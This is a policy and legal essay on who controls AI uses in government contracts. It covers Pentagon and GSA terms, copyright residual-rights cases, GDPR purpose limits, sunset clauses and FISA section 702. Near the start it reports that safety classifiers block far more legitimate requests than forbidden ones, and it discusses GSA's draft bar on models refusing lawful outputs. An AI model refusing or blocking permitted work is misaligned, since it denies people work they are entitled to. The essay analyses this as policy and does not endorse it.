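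Classifiers make mistakes, and on a large system they make many. Suppose the Pentagon sends a million requests a day, of which 100 break the terms. A classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks one in every thousand of the rest would stop 95 forbidden requests and about 1,000 permitted ones. More than nine in ten of the requests it blocked would be legitimate work, some of it urgent, so the customer would soon ask for looser settings.

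The contract may not let OpenAI refuse a lawful use. Tillipman asks which term prevails if the safety stack blocks one, and the published wording doesn't settle this. In his January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests that the permission would prevail. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company does not get to make operational decisions. He hoped its models would be good enough that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". The protection therefore depends on OpenAI's bargaining power, which will shrink if competitors offer equally good models with fewer controls. A supplier that relies on technical limits should get a term stating that it may apply them to lawful uses and that doing so is not a breach.

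### Whether suppliers should set such limits

The government argues that a company should not decide how the armed forces operate, because generals answer to elected leaders, unlike Amodei and Altman. It also argues that commanders need to know a tool will work during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Two of the three appeals judges expressed related worries at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Katsas said the model might not work in ways the government wanted, and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box".

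This is a strong argument against a supplier that could switch off a model during a battle, but a weaker one against a restriction that both sides sign in advance, because the Pentagon can plan around a known limit or buy from another supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no hidden access to its models once they were running in a national security system.

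The argument applies more to OpenAI's arrangement than to Anthropic's. A company that runs the servers and updates the classifiers can interrupt an operation, while Anthropic could only complain afterwards. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a shutdown in mid-operation and looked like agreement rather than constraint. But that risk is gone only if the safety stack is weaker than OpenAI claims. If the stack works as claimed, the government has accepted a technical veto from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for wanting a written one.

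The government could better object that these limits bind only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to promise the government whatever it wanted. If several companies sell models of similar ability, the Pentagon can move a forbidden task to the supplier with the loosest terms, and the first company's restriction then protects almost nobody. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would help only if the others wanted them. Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should settle these questions. A statute would at least apply to every model the Pentagon uses, though Congress has so far not regulated even purchased data.

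### Civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a similar rule for civilian contracts in March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also stated that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The Pentagon terms that OpenAI published leave open whether a safety stack may block a lawful use, but this draft would not have allowed it. The draft did not require companies to retrain their models, so refusals that came from a model's training might have remained.

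After industry objected, GSA's June draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It also dropped the rule against refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The narrower licence matters most for new capabilities. Under the March draft, an agency that bought a model to answer letters could have used it to profile the people who wrote them, as long as that was lawful. Under the June draft, the agency would have needed a contract whose scope included profiling.

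GSA has since issued a final clause, which took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause is a deviation from the agency's regulations and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The government may suspend its use of a model at any time. Suppliers have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, but GSA can keep using the model after such a report.

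Anthropic still sells to civilian agencies. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 27 October 2026) reports a new deal that gives them 40% off the usage price of Claude models. Suppliers to these agencies cannot rely on their ordinary usage policies to keep a restriction in force, because GSA's final AI contract clause takes precedence over any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). GSA can also revise the clause, so a policy that is compatible with this version may conflict with the next.

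## Who holds the uses nobody foresaw

GSA's March draft would have let an agency use a model for any lawful purpose, while its June draft would have held the agency to the purposes in each contract. The drafts therefore treat a use that nobody mentioned in opposite ways. A prohibition list permits any use it doesn't name, while a permission list forbids any use it doesn't name. A contract's residual uses are those it neither expressly permits nor expressly forbids, and new AI capabilities keep adding to them.

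AI companies' terms for the general public are mostly prohibition lists. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, for example, forbids customers to track a person's location, emotional state or communications "without their consent". A permission list would hardly work for a chatbot, because nobody could write down everything people might ask it to do. But a company can forbid only the harmful uses it has thought of, and customers may pursue the others until it amends the policy.

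### Residual rights

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), studied contracts that leave gaps because the parties cannot foresee everything and because spelling out a remote possibility may cost more than it is worth. Somebody still has to decide what happens in a gap. Grossman and Hart call this power a residual right of control, and they treat it as the essence of ownership. The owner of a machine, for example, may use it in any way that no contract or law rules out. When a new use appears, whoever holds the residual right can go ahead, and the other party has to bargain for it.

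Suppose a new capability gives an agency a use worth $8 million a year but costs the supplier $2 million in lost business. If the supplier holds the residual uses, the agency has to buy permission. If they split the $6 million net gain equally, the agency pays $5 million, which is the supplier's $2 million loss plus its $3 million share. If the agency holds the residual uses, it pays nothing and the supplier loses $2 million. The use goes ahead either way. Now suppose the supplier would lose $12 million. If it held the residual uses, it would refuse to sell permission. If the agency held them, the supplier would have to pay at least $8 million to stop a use it had never considered.

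These sums leave out people who are not parties to the contract. If the new use is profiling that does the public $50 million of harm, a supplier that can sell permission for $5 million may well do so. Leaving residual uses with the supplier protects the public only if the supplier will turn down money for the public's sake, or if someone else, such as a court, must also agree.

Grossman, Hart and Moore were mainly interested in investment. An agency that has spent heavily on software built around one model is in a weak position if it needs the supplier's permission for each new use, so it may invest less. A supplier that cannot charge for new uses has less reason to develop them. In their theory, roughly, control should go to the party whose investment matters more. That is sensible for dividing profits between two companies but a poor guide to who should decide on surveillance.

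### Films on television and books on screens

Courts have argued about residual uses in copyright licences for about a century. An author permits a film studio or publisher to use a work in one way, a new medium appears decades later, and both sides claim the right to use the work in it. The author is like an AI supplier, and the studio or publisher is like the supplier's customer.

In 1930 Hans Bartsch, who held the film rights to a German musical known in America as *Maytime*, assigned them to Warner Brothers. The contract granted "the motion picture rights throughout the world", including the right to "license and exhibit" the films. MGM acquired these rights, made a very successful film and began licensing it for television in 1958. Bartsch's widow sued, and the federal appeals court in New York ruled for MGM. Friendly (1968), who wrote the opinion in *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer,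 Inc*, reasoned that to "exhibit" a film is to show it by any method. He also noted that knowledgeable people in the industry had recognised television's possibilities by 1930, and that Bartsch was an experienced businessman.

The ordinary verb "exhibit" decided the case, rather than either of the two phrases in the contract that looked as if they would settle it. One allowed the studio to reproduce the work by cinematography "or any process analogous thereto". Friendly gravely doubted that this apparent catch-all covered television, because the technology was so different. The other reserved to Bartsch all other rights, including any that "may hereafter come into existence". Friendly read this as a truism, meaning only that Bartsch kept whatever he had not granted.

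Friendly described two rules that a court might apply to such a grant. The court can limit the grant to the unambiguous core of its words, which for film rights in 1930 meant showing films in cinemas, or it can include every use that the words may reasonably describe. He preferred the second rule. Bartsch was dead, and nobody could reconstruct what he and the studio had intended nearly 40 years earlier. A grantor who wanted an exception could have negotiated one. The narrow rule also risked a deadlock in which neither side could put the film on television without the other's consent.

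Twenty years later the federal appeals court for the western states came close to the narrow rule. A 1969 licence let the makers of the film *Medium Cool* show it, with a song in it, in cinemas and "by means of television". Paramount, which had acquired the licence, sold about 2,725 videocassettes. Hug (1988), in *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, held that the licence did not cover them. A broadcaster decides what to show and when, but the owner of a cassette can watch it at any time. Home video recorders were unknown in 1969, so the filmmakers could not have paid for cassette rights, and Paramount should not "reap the entire windfall". Hug also relied on a clause reserving all other rights to the song's owner, which he read as excluding uses the parties had not contemplated. That clause was weaker than the one Friendly had called a truism.

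The windfall was much larger in a dispute about *Fantasia*. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to record *The Rite of Spring* "in any manner, medium or form" for one film, for $6,000. Disney released the film on video in 1991 and took in more than $360 million. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), the New York appeals court held that the grant was broad enough to cover video. *License Grant and Scope*, a textbook chapter that reprints much of the opinion, includes the court's reply to Hug. Judge Leval conceded that it was "not an altogether happy solution" to deprive an author of unforeseen profits, but he thought it worse to deprive Disney of rights that a reader would reasonably find in the contract. He denied that this favoured licensees, because whichever side wants to depart from the most reasonable reading has to negotiate for different wording.

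Disney had not won outright. The court left a different clause for trial, according to FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney’s Fantasia On Videocassettes*, written by the lawyer who had represented Bartsch. That clause tied Disney's rights to performance in theatres with certain music licences, and might still have ruled out selling videos for home viewing. A broad grant can therefore be narrowed by a condition elsewhere in the contract that assumes the old medium.

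Authors did better with e-books. In contracts signed between 1961 and 1982, William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker had given their publishers the right to "print, publish and sell the work in book form". Rosetta Books then bought electronic rights from the authors, and Random House sued the day after Rosetta began selling the e-books. Stein (2001), in *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, applied the reasonable reading and still refused to stop the sales. If "in book form" had meant every kind of book, the contracts would not have needed separate permissions for book-club editions and Braille. The authors had also crossed out some of the rights on the publishers' printed forms. Listing the rights granted suggested that the authors kept the rest.

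Stein added that e-books were a separate medium because readers could search, annotate and link the text. That distinction is less convincing, since a videocassette also lets people do things they cannot do in a cinema. The decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because the appeals court affirmed it without deciding the "ultimate merits" and the parties soon settled (Law Journal Newsletters, *Random House Suit Brings Renewed Push for E-Book Rights in Older Contracts*, 2012).

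### "Now known or hereafter devised"

Studios and publishers responded to such disputes by asking for written rights to use works in future technologies. The 1973 contract for songs in *American Graffiti* allowed Lucasfilm to show the film "by any means or methods now or hereafter known". A court found this wording clear enough to cover videocassettes, and Hug treated the *Medium Cool* licence differently partly because it had no such words.

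Similar wording decided who held the electronic rights to *Julie of the Wolves*, a children's novel whose contract dates from 1971. The contract referred to "computer, computer-stored, mechanical or other electronic means now known or hereafter invented", as Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules for HarperCollins in Open Road E-Book Dispute* reports. *HarperCollins Publishers LLC v. Open Road Integrated Media, LLP* (Buchwald, 2014) held that this covered e-books, although no market for them existed in 1971. But the same clause required HarperCollins to get the author's written consent before licensing such uses. A contract can therefore give one side the rights to future uses and the other side a veto over them.

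Lisa Meyer asks whether the phrase "now known or herein after devised" prevents litigation. It often helps, but it extends a right only to new forms of the activity the clause describes. In a case that Stein cites, a New York court held that a broadcasting right covering television and any similar device "now known or hereafter to be made known" did not extend to videocassettes, because playing a cassette is too unlike broadcasting. Stein also had to interpret another clause, which let a publisher make Xerox copies and use other kinds of copying "now in use or hereafter developed". He took it to mean future kinds of photocopying.

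*Bartsch* shows that reserving "all other rights" may not be enough for an AI supplier that wants to keep the rights to future uses. The court reads the grant first, and if the grant is broad, little remains to reserve. The supplier has to limit the grant itself: "A use that becomes possible or affordable only through a capability released after signing is outside this permission until the Supplier agrees to it in writing, even if the words of the permission could describe it." The two sides could still dispute whether a use depended on the new capability, so this wording suits a few sensitive uses better than everyday office work.

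Some countries limit such grants by law. Until 2008, German law invalidated an author's grant of rights for any type of use that was unknown when the author signed. The law now allows such a grant if it is in writing, but the licensee must tell the author before starting the new use, and the author then has three months to withdraw. The author is also entitled to separate payment. An AI contract could adopt the notice requirement and the three-month period. The supplier would at least learn of a new use before it began, and its silence would count as consent, which would reduce the risk of deadlock.

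### Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon

The copyright decisions do not bind a court interpreting an AI contract, but lawyers could use the same arguments. Suppose a contract permits an agency to use a model for "intelligence analysis". On a reasonable reading, that includes assembling purchased data into profiles, and the supplier should have negotiated an exception if it wanted one. The supplier could hardly argue, as the song's owner did in *Cohen*, that nobody knew of the technology. AI companies publicly predict rapid progress, so they are more like Bartsch, who had reason to know that television might come.

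Amodei wrote in February 2026 that mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons "have never been included in our contracts" with the Pentagon. Taken literally, this means the contracts listed permitted uses, and the Pentagon could not use Claude for these two purposes because nobody had granted them. One of the contracts fits that reading. According to Tillipman, it was a two-year prototype agreement from July 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million, and such an agreement may well specify the work. But Amodei also calls the two uses "exceptions", which better fits a broad permission with two prohibitions. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which description is right.

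If the earlier terms were permission lists, Anthropic could withhold the analysis of purchased data, or any other dangerous use that neither side had imagined, without having foreseen it. The demand for "any lawful use" then went much further than deleting two restrictions, because it would have given the Pentagon every lawful use the lists left out. That would also explain why Anthropic suddenly needed explicit prohibitions, since a general permission allows any lawful use the contract doesn't mention, whereas a permission list withholds it.

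Anthropic's offer would have given up most of this protection. Amodei proposed "expansive terms" with the two safeguards, which amounts to a list of two prohibited uses. The Pentagon could still have gone ahead with any other lawful use, even if a new model in 2027 made that use dangerous. If the Pentagon's assurance is binding, OpenAI kept one part of the older approach, because intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement before using its system.

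### Purpose limitation in EU law

European data protection law makes permission lists compulsory. Under the GDPR, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Each organisation writes its own list, but must write it before collecting the data, when it may not know what a future model could extract from the data. The GDPR does not apply to national security, so it would not restrain an intelligence agency.

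The word "incompatible" leaves room for new uses. An organisation can obtain people's consent to a new purpose or rely on a law that allows it. Otherwise it has to ask whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The relevant factors include:

- the link between the two purposes
- the organisation's relationship with the people concerned
- the sensitivity of the data
- the likely consequences for those people
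- safeguards such as encryption

Scientific research and statistics generally count as compatible if the organisation takes suitable precautions.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test in *Digi* (2022). A Hungarian internet provider had copied customers' data into a separate database to run tests and fix a server fault. The Court saw a real link between fixing faults and providing the service customers had paid for, so the new purpose could be compatible. But the company could not keep the copy for longer than the tests required. The exception meant that the company did not have to ask every customer's permission for the repair. Its weakness is that the organisation that wants the new use makes the first judgment about compatibility, and the people affected may never hear of it.

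### One update under four clauses

Suppose a city buys a model to help with letters from residents. Two years later, an update lets it work out who wrote an anonymous complaint by comparing writing styles. It can also now use complaints about weak water pressure to predict where a pipe is about to burst. The table assumes that no other law applies.

| The city may use the model ... | Naming anonymous writers | Predicting burst pipes | Who has to ask for a change |
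|---|---|---|---|
| for anything except facial recognition and tracking people's location | Allowed | Allowed | The supplier, to stop the naming |
| only to sort, summarise and answer residents' letters | Probably forbidden | Forbidden | The city, to start the predictions |
| for those purposes and any compatible purpose | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed | Nobody |
| to improve city services | Open to argument | Allowed | The supplier, to stop the naming |

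The prohibition list fails because its author thought of faces and locations but not writing style. The narrow permission list does better, though the city could argue that it must know who wrote a letter to answer it. The supplier would reply that people who leave out their names are not asking for a personal answer. The exception for compatible purposes separates the two abilities best. Residents who complain about water pressure want the city to repair the pipes, while those who complain anonymously want to stay anonymous and may suffer if the city identifies them. But these are judgments about particular facts, and the city would be the first to make them.

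### The price of asking permission

The narrow list in the table also blocks the burst-pipe predictions, which nobody would object to. Hollywood had the same problem. When *Cohen* was decided in 1988, about 20,000 films were available on videocassette, but rights disputes and refusals to sign had blocked dozens of others, including *Bringing Up Baby*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Video Rights Ruling a Thorn for Hollywood*. The blocked films were few by comparison, so people who stood to profit from a new use usually managed to agree. That is somewhat reassuring about harmless uses, but it also means that a supplier may give up its veto if offered enough money.

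Leaving new uses with the grantor can even speed them up. Publishers Weekly's *Rosetta Defends Right to Release Disputed E-Books* (2001) reported authors' groups' argument that Random House might issue 2,000 of its older titles as e-books and still leave more than 90% of its older titles unavailable. Smaller companies could publish the rest if authors held the rights. The groups had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Their argument also applies less well to AI, because the customer is usually the one that wants the new use.

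Whether the delay is worth accepting depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose an agency thinks of 300 new uses a year, of which a careful reviewer would refuse six. If waiting for an answer costs $2,000 a use, the delay to the 294 harmless uses costs $588,000. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, the permission list is worthwhile if the six refused uses would have done more than $98,000 of harm each. Profiling a population would easily do that much harm, but anything the agency could do with its own spreadsheets probably wouldn't.

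Constant requests also pressure both sides to write broader purposes. A company can collect data for "marketing purposes" or "future research", although the EU's data protection regulators warned in 2013 that such phrases are usually too vague. The extreme case is a permission list whose only entry is "all lawful purposes". A drafter can test a proposed purpose by trying to name a realistic use it would exclude. "To improve city services" fails this test because a city can describe almost anything it does as an improvement.

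A permission list mainly guards against new kinds of use. A drafter still has to add a limit on numbers or effects to prevent too much of a permitted use, such as the ten million lookups.

A contract can set different defaults for different uses. Ohm's proposal would forbid reverse searches, a sensitive police technique, unless Congress permits them, and would not restrict other police work. An AI contract could do the same for records about people: "The Agency may use the Model for any lawful purpose that does not involve records about members of the public. It may use such records only for the purposes in Schedule A." The Agency would then need no approval for most harmless uses, but would need approval for a new way of profiling people, even one nobody had thought of at signing. The contract would still have to define a record about a member of the public. For records without names, it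 would work to test whether a person can be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used".

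## Sunset clauses, reviews and reopening terms

A list like Schedule A reflects what the parties knew when they signed it, but parties and legislators can arrange for somebody to revisit a text later. A sunset clause ends a law or contract term on a set date unless somebody renews it. A mandatory review requires an official to examine the text and report on it by a certain date. A delegated power lets a regulator change part of a law without a new vote in the legislature. A reopening term requires the parties to a contract to renegotiate when a stated event occurs.

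People often fail to agree when they look again, so the effect of all these devices depends mostly on what happens if nobody acts.

### Expiring powers and expiring restrictions

When a law that grants a power expires, the user has to stop unless legislators renew it. For example, an agency allowed to search a database until 2028 would then have to stop searching it. If a restriction expires instead, the user can do what it prohibited without legislators voting to allow it. In 1994 the US Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and when the ban expired in September 2004, manufacturers could sell them again.

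| Device | If nobody acts | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset on a power | The power ends | The people it was used on |
| Sunset on a restriction | The restriction ends | The user |
| Mandatory review or delegated power to update | The text stays the same | The user, if new capabilities have reduced coverage |
| Reopening term | The contract's provision for failed talks applies | Depends on that provision |

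A restriction that expires every two years unless renewed needs four renewals to last ten years. If each renewal has an 80% chance of passing, the restriction has about a 41% chance (0.8^4) of lasting ten years. A permanent restriction with a 5% chance of repeal at each of the same four dates has about an 81% chance of lasting that long.

The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, but they probably aren't, because a restriction that passed once usually has steady supporters. Suppose half of the restrictions were certain to be renewed and the other half had a 60% chance each time. The average chance at the first vote would still be 80%, but about 56% of the restrictions would last ten years. That is better than 41%, but still low for limits that people want to keep.

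Legislators can also renew a law without updating it. Since 1988, a US federal law with a sunset clause has banned guns that metal detectors cannot detect. By December 2013, when the law was due to expire, people could print plastic guns at home. Such a gun could comply with the law by including a piece of metal, even if its owner could take the metal out. Some senators wanted to require metal that could not be removed, but Congress renewed the old text for another ten years.

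A drafter can often choose whether a sunset clause ends a prohibition or a permission, and should normally have it end the permission. Under the wording "The Agency shall not analyse purchased data before 2028", the agency may start analysing the data in 2028 if the parties do nothing. Under "The Agency may analyse purchased data until 2028, subject to the limits in clause 4", it must stop in 2028 unless the parties renew the permission.

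### The case for temporary laws and the case against

Jacob Gersen gives the best-known defence of sunsets in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators know little about a newly recognised risk when they first respond to it, and a temporary statute lets them act now and decide again with better information. Gersen would therefore presume in favour of temporary laws for new risks. An end date also shifts power towards the legislature, because an agency that wants to keep its temporary authority has to come back and explain how it has used it.

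Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), makes a similar case for laws on innovation, but puts more weight on evaluation. Legislators can try a rule on a limited group for a limited time and then compare the results with their original aims. Without that evaluation, they learn little more from a temporary law than from a permanent one. Companies would have some reason to complain that they cannot plan around a law that might disappear, but legislators can amend a permanent law at any time too, and a sunset at least tells companies when the next decision is due.

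Rebecca Kysar argues against temporary laws in *Lasting Legislation* (2011), partly because each expiry date gives interest groups another chance to bargain and legislators another chance to collect the groups' support. For example, Congress created the federal research tax credit as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Until then, companies that wanted the credit had to keep lobbying for it.

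Those companies were organised and knew what they stood to lose. When the limit is on surveillance, the agency and its suppliers are the organised side, and most of the people whose records the agency buys don't know it has them. Kysar's objection is therefore stronger against a sunset on a restriction than against a sunset on a power, because the unorganised side has to defend the restriction every few years.

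### Counter-terrorism powers and section 215

Legislatures have often attached sunset clauses to police powers introduced after a terrorist attack, and many of those powers have been renewed several times. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of November 1974 and was due to last six months. Parliament renewed it or passed new temporary versions for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with permanent legislation in 2000.

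The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept an end date for section 215, on business records, and then extended that section four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it. During those years the government was collecting phone records in bulk under the secret reading of "relevant". Officials had written a classified description of the programme for members of Congress, but the House intelligence committee did not pass the 2011 version on to the other members. As a result, many of them did not know about the bulk collection when the sunset required them to vote on section 215.

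Edward Snowden disclosed the programme before Section 215 next came up for renewal, in June 2015. The section lapsed for a day before Congress restored it with a ban on bulk collection. The disclosure gave members a reason to change the law, and the deadline made it hard for supporters of the programme to avoid a vote. The law on stored email had no such deadline, and a bill to protect stored email passed the House unanimously but did not become law.

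Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and Congress did not renew it. The FBI could still use it for investigations that had begun before the lapse. Such an exception can last for many years, because an investigation of a foreign intelligence service can stay open that long.

### Section 702 after 12 June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA monitor foreigners' messages and incidentally collect Americans' messages in the process. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a "certification" that sets out how the agencies will choose targets and search the results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can approve it for up to a year. The government then directs American companies to hand over messages, and the agencies don't need a separate court order for each target.

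Section 702 of FISA was due to expire on 20 April 2026. According to *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), the House rejected an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes, so Congress moved the deadline to 30 April. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the House then passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up, and that Congress moved the deadline again. On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension. Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time since Congress created it in 2008, as the privacy group EPIC had predicted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026). EPIC blamed Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms, which had been a normal part of earlier renewals.

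Yet collection continued, because the 2008 statute's transition terms keep any "order, authorization, or directive" already in force until its own expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the court can still supervise and enforce these directives, and that companies that comply are still protected from lawsuits. The order was still secret when the Service wrote, but lawmakers and congressional aides had said that the court approved a year of collection in March. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) gives the date as 17 March 2026. If that is correct, collection can continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse.

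In 2008, after the predecessor of section 702 had expired, the surveillance court ruled on similar terms. Yahoo refused to obey a directive that the government had issued before the expiry, and the court held that the directive was still binding. The Brennan Center opposes the programme in its present form, but it says that Congress later strengthened the wording and agrees that companies must comply. A company that refuses faces fines of at least $250,000 a day. Even so, the advocacy group Restore the Fourth (2026) reports that one provider believed during the 2024 debate that a lapse would end its obligation.

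If Congress does nothing before the orders expire, the government will generally have to obtain an individual order for each target whose messages it collects in this way, showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Almost 350,000 targets a year would mean about 950 applications a day, and many of the present targets would probably not qualify. Inaction would therefore eventually restrain the agencies severely, but the transition terms postponed that result for nine months.

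Six days before the lapse, the chairs of two Senate committees had urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that would fill the gap. Such an order probably could not compel American companies to hand over messages, which is the main thing section 702 does. Still, a sunset on one power is weaker if whoever holds it has a substitute.

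### What the transition terms did

Without transition terms, a sunset could interrupt an investigation, and companies would have to guess which requests they could obey. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that the government says section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. Many legislators would therefore never accept a sudden stop.

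The transition terms also changed the bargaining, because members who wanted a warrant requirement could vote against an extension without ending collection the next day. Supporters of renewal warned that collection would stop on 12 June, and their opponents replied that it would not. Demand Progress, another advocacy group, made a similar point about the April deadline, calling it "real for the statute" but not for the programme. The terms therefore made a lapse less harmful and probably more likely.

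The length of the transition period depends on when the government last went to court, because the period runs from the date of the court's last approval. An approval on the day before the lapse would have given the agencies almost a full year beyond the two-year renewal that had just ended. Agencies also choose targets without returning to the court, and nothing in the terms obviously prevents them from adding new ones during the transition. A contract could avoid both problems by letting existing work continue for 60 days after a permission expires and barring new tasks in that time.

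The yearly approval may have restrained the agencies more than the sunset did. CyberScoop reports that the court's opinion of 17 March came with the new certification. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the programme, said the court had found major compliance problems, and the Justice Department is appealing because the ruling blocked certain tools for analysing communications. Lawfare reports that Congress had previously renewed the whole power for more than five years at a time. A judge who reviews the methods every year can object to a new tool soon after it appears.

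### What renewal changed

The last full renewal, in April 2024, shows that a deadline can lead lawmakers to both tighten and loosen limits on surveillance. The House Speaker cut the renewal's length to two years to win votes. The Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, counts 56 reforms in it. A proposal to require a warrant before officials search the collected messages for Americans' data failed in the House in a 212–212 tie, according to The Record. The renewal also widened the range of companies that the government can order to help, after the surveillance court ruled that one undisclosed type of company fell outside the old definition. In a letter published by the advocacy group Free Press, a coalition called this expansion "overbroad".

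The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law put the FBI's existing approval procedures into statute, so it probably doesn't account for all of the fall. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to improve its procedures before Congress looked at them.

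The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law draws the opposite lesson from these repeated disputes and wants Congress to make section 702 permanent, amending it when necessary. That would remove the risk of losing valuable intelligence by accident. It would also remove the main reason for the programme's supporters to negotiate, because the agencies would keep their powers if Congress did nothing.

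### The defence bill

Supporters have tried to renew section 702 before the new Congress meets in January 2027. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds wants to attach renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but Himes, also a Democrat, wants to renew section 702 before they take control because he expects "a very different 702" next year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner also favours renewal before then, while Wyden opposes it without major reforms. More than 25 civil society groups have objected to adding the extension without adequate debate while negotiators from the two chambers settle the bill's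 final text.

On 18 November negotiators had still not decided whether to include it. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Attaching a renewal to a larger bill in this way removes much of the review that a sunset is supposed to provide. A member of Congress who opposes section 702 would also have to vote against soldiers' pay and the rest of the defence budget. A sunset clause could require a separate bill for any renewal, but a later Congress could ignore that requirement. The parties to a contract can bind themselves more firmly, for example by agreeing that a permission to analyse personal records can be renewed only in a document that deals with nothing else.

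Faisal also reports that leaders have agreed to add a ban on selling certain advanced AI chips to China "for at least 18 months". If the ban expires after 18 months unless renewed, chipmakers will gain from a delay in renewal, unlike the agencies that depend on section 702.

### Reviews in AI law

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. It also requires wider evaluations in 2028 and 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission must send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, but neither has to act on them.

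The Commission can change some parts of the Act without a new law. It can add a high-risk use in an area the Act already lists, such as policing or employment, if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. It can also change the compute threshold for general-purpose models. The Parliament or the Council can block such a change within three months. The Commission's powers to make these changes run for five years from August 2024 and then extend automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission cannot use these powers to prohibit a practice, but it can recommend that legislators do so.

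Legislators added the ban on fake intimate images, the only practice added to the prohibited list so far, through the bill that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, not through an annual review. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but in early 2026 many people were angry that users of the chatbot Grok were undressing women in photographs. Industry badly wanted the postponement, and the duties would have applied from 2 August if the bill had failed. That deadline gave opponents of the ban a reason not to hold up the whole bill over it, which a duty to write a report would not have done.

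Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which required businesses to disclose in some situations that a customer was dealing with generative AI, was due to expire in May 2025. That spring, legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. Before the change, people in licensed occupations had to disclose any use of generative AI in dealing with a client. Afterward, they had to do so only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that involve sensitive data and personal medical or legal advice. Other businesses had to disclose it only when clearly asked.

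Utah is therefore an example of a review that narrowed a restriction. The narrower duty may well be more sensible, since few people need a warning that software helped to schedule an appointment. But businesses also had a strong position, because the whole duty would have expired if legislators had done nothing. The Act also created an office that can relax other state rules for companies that test AI products, and that office had the same end date. This helped the Act's supporters, because companies that valued the office had a reason to want the Act renewed. A drafter who cannot avoid a sunset on a restriction can copy this by having the restriction expire together with something the user wants.

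California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology, and to send recommendations to the legislature. These are only advisory, so the existing definitions apply unless legislators change them. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, so the process cannot have changed anything yet. New York's reports start a year later.

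The AI Act's annual check would be stronger if failing to act on it had a consequence. Legislators could let a regulator's proposed addition to a list take effect after six months unless they vote it down. Courts might not allow this for criminal prohibitions, and a regulator could use it to extend rules too far. The risk seems acceptable for reporting duties, where a mistake would create some paperwork for companies.

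### Policies that the supplier can rewrite

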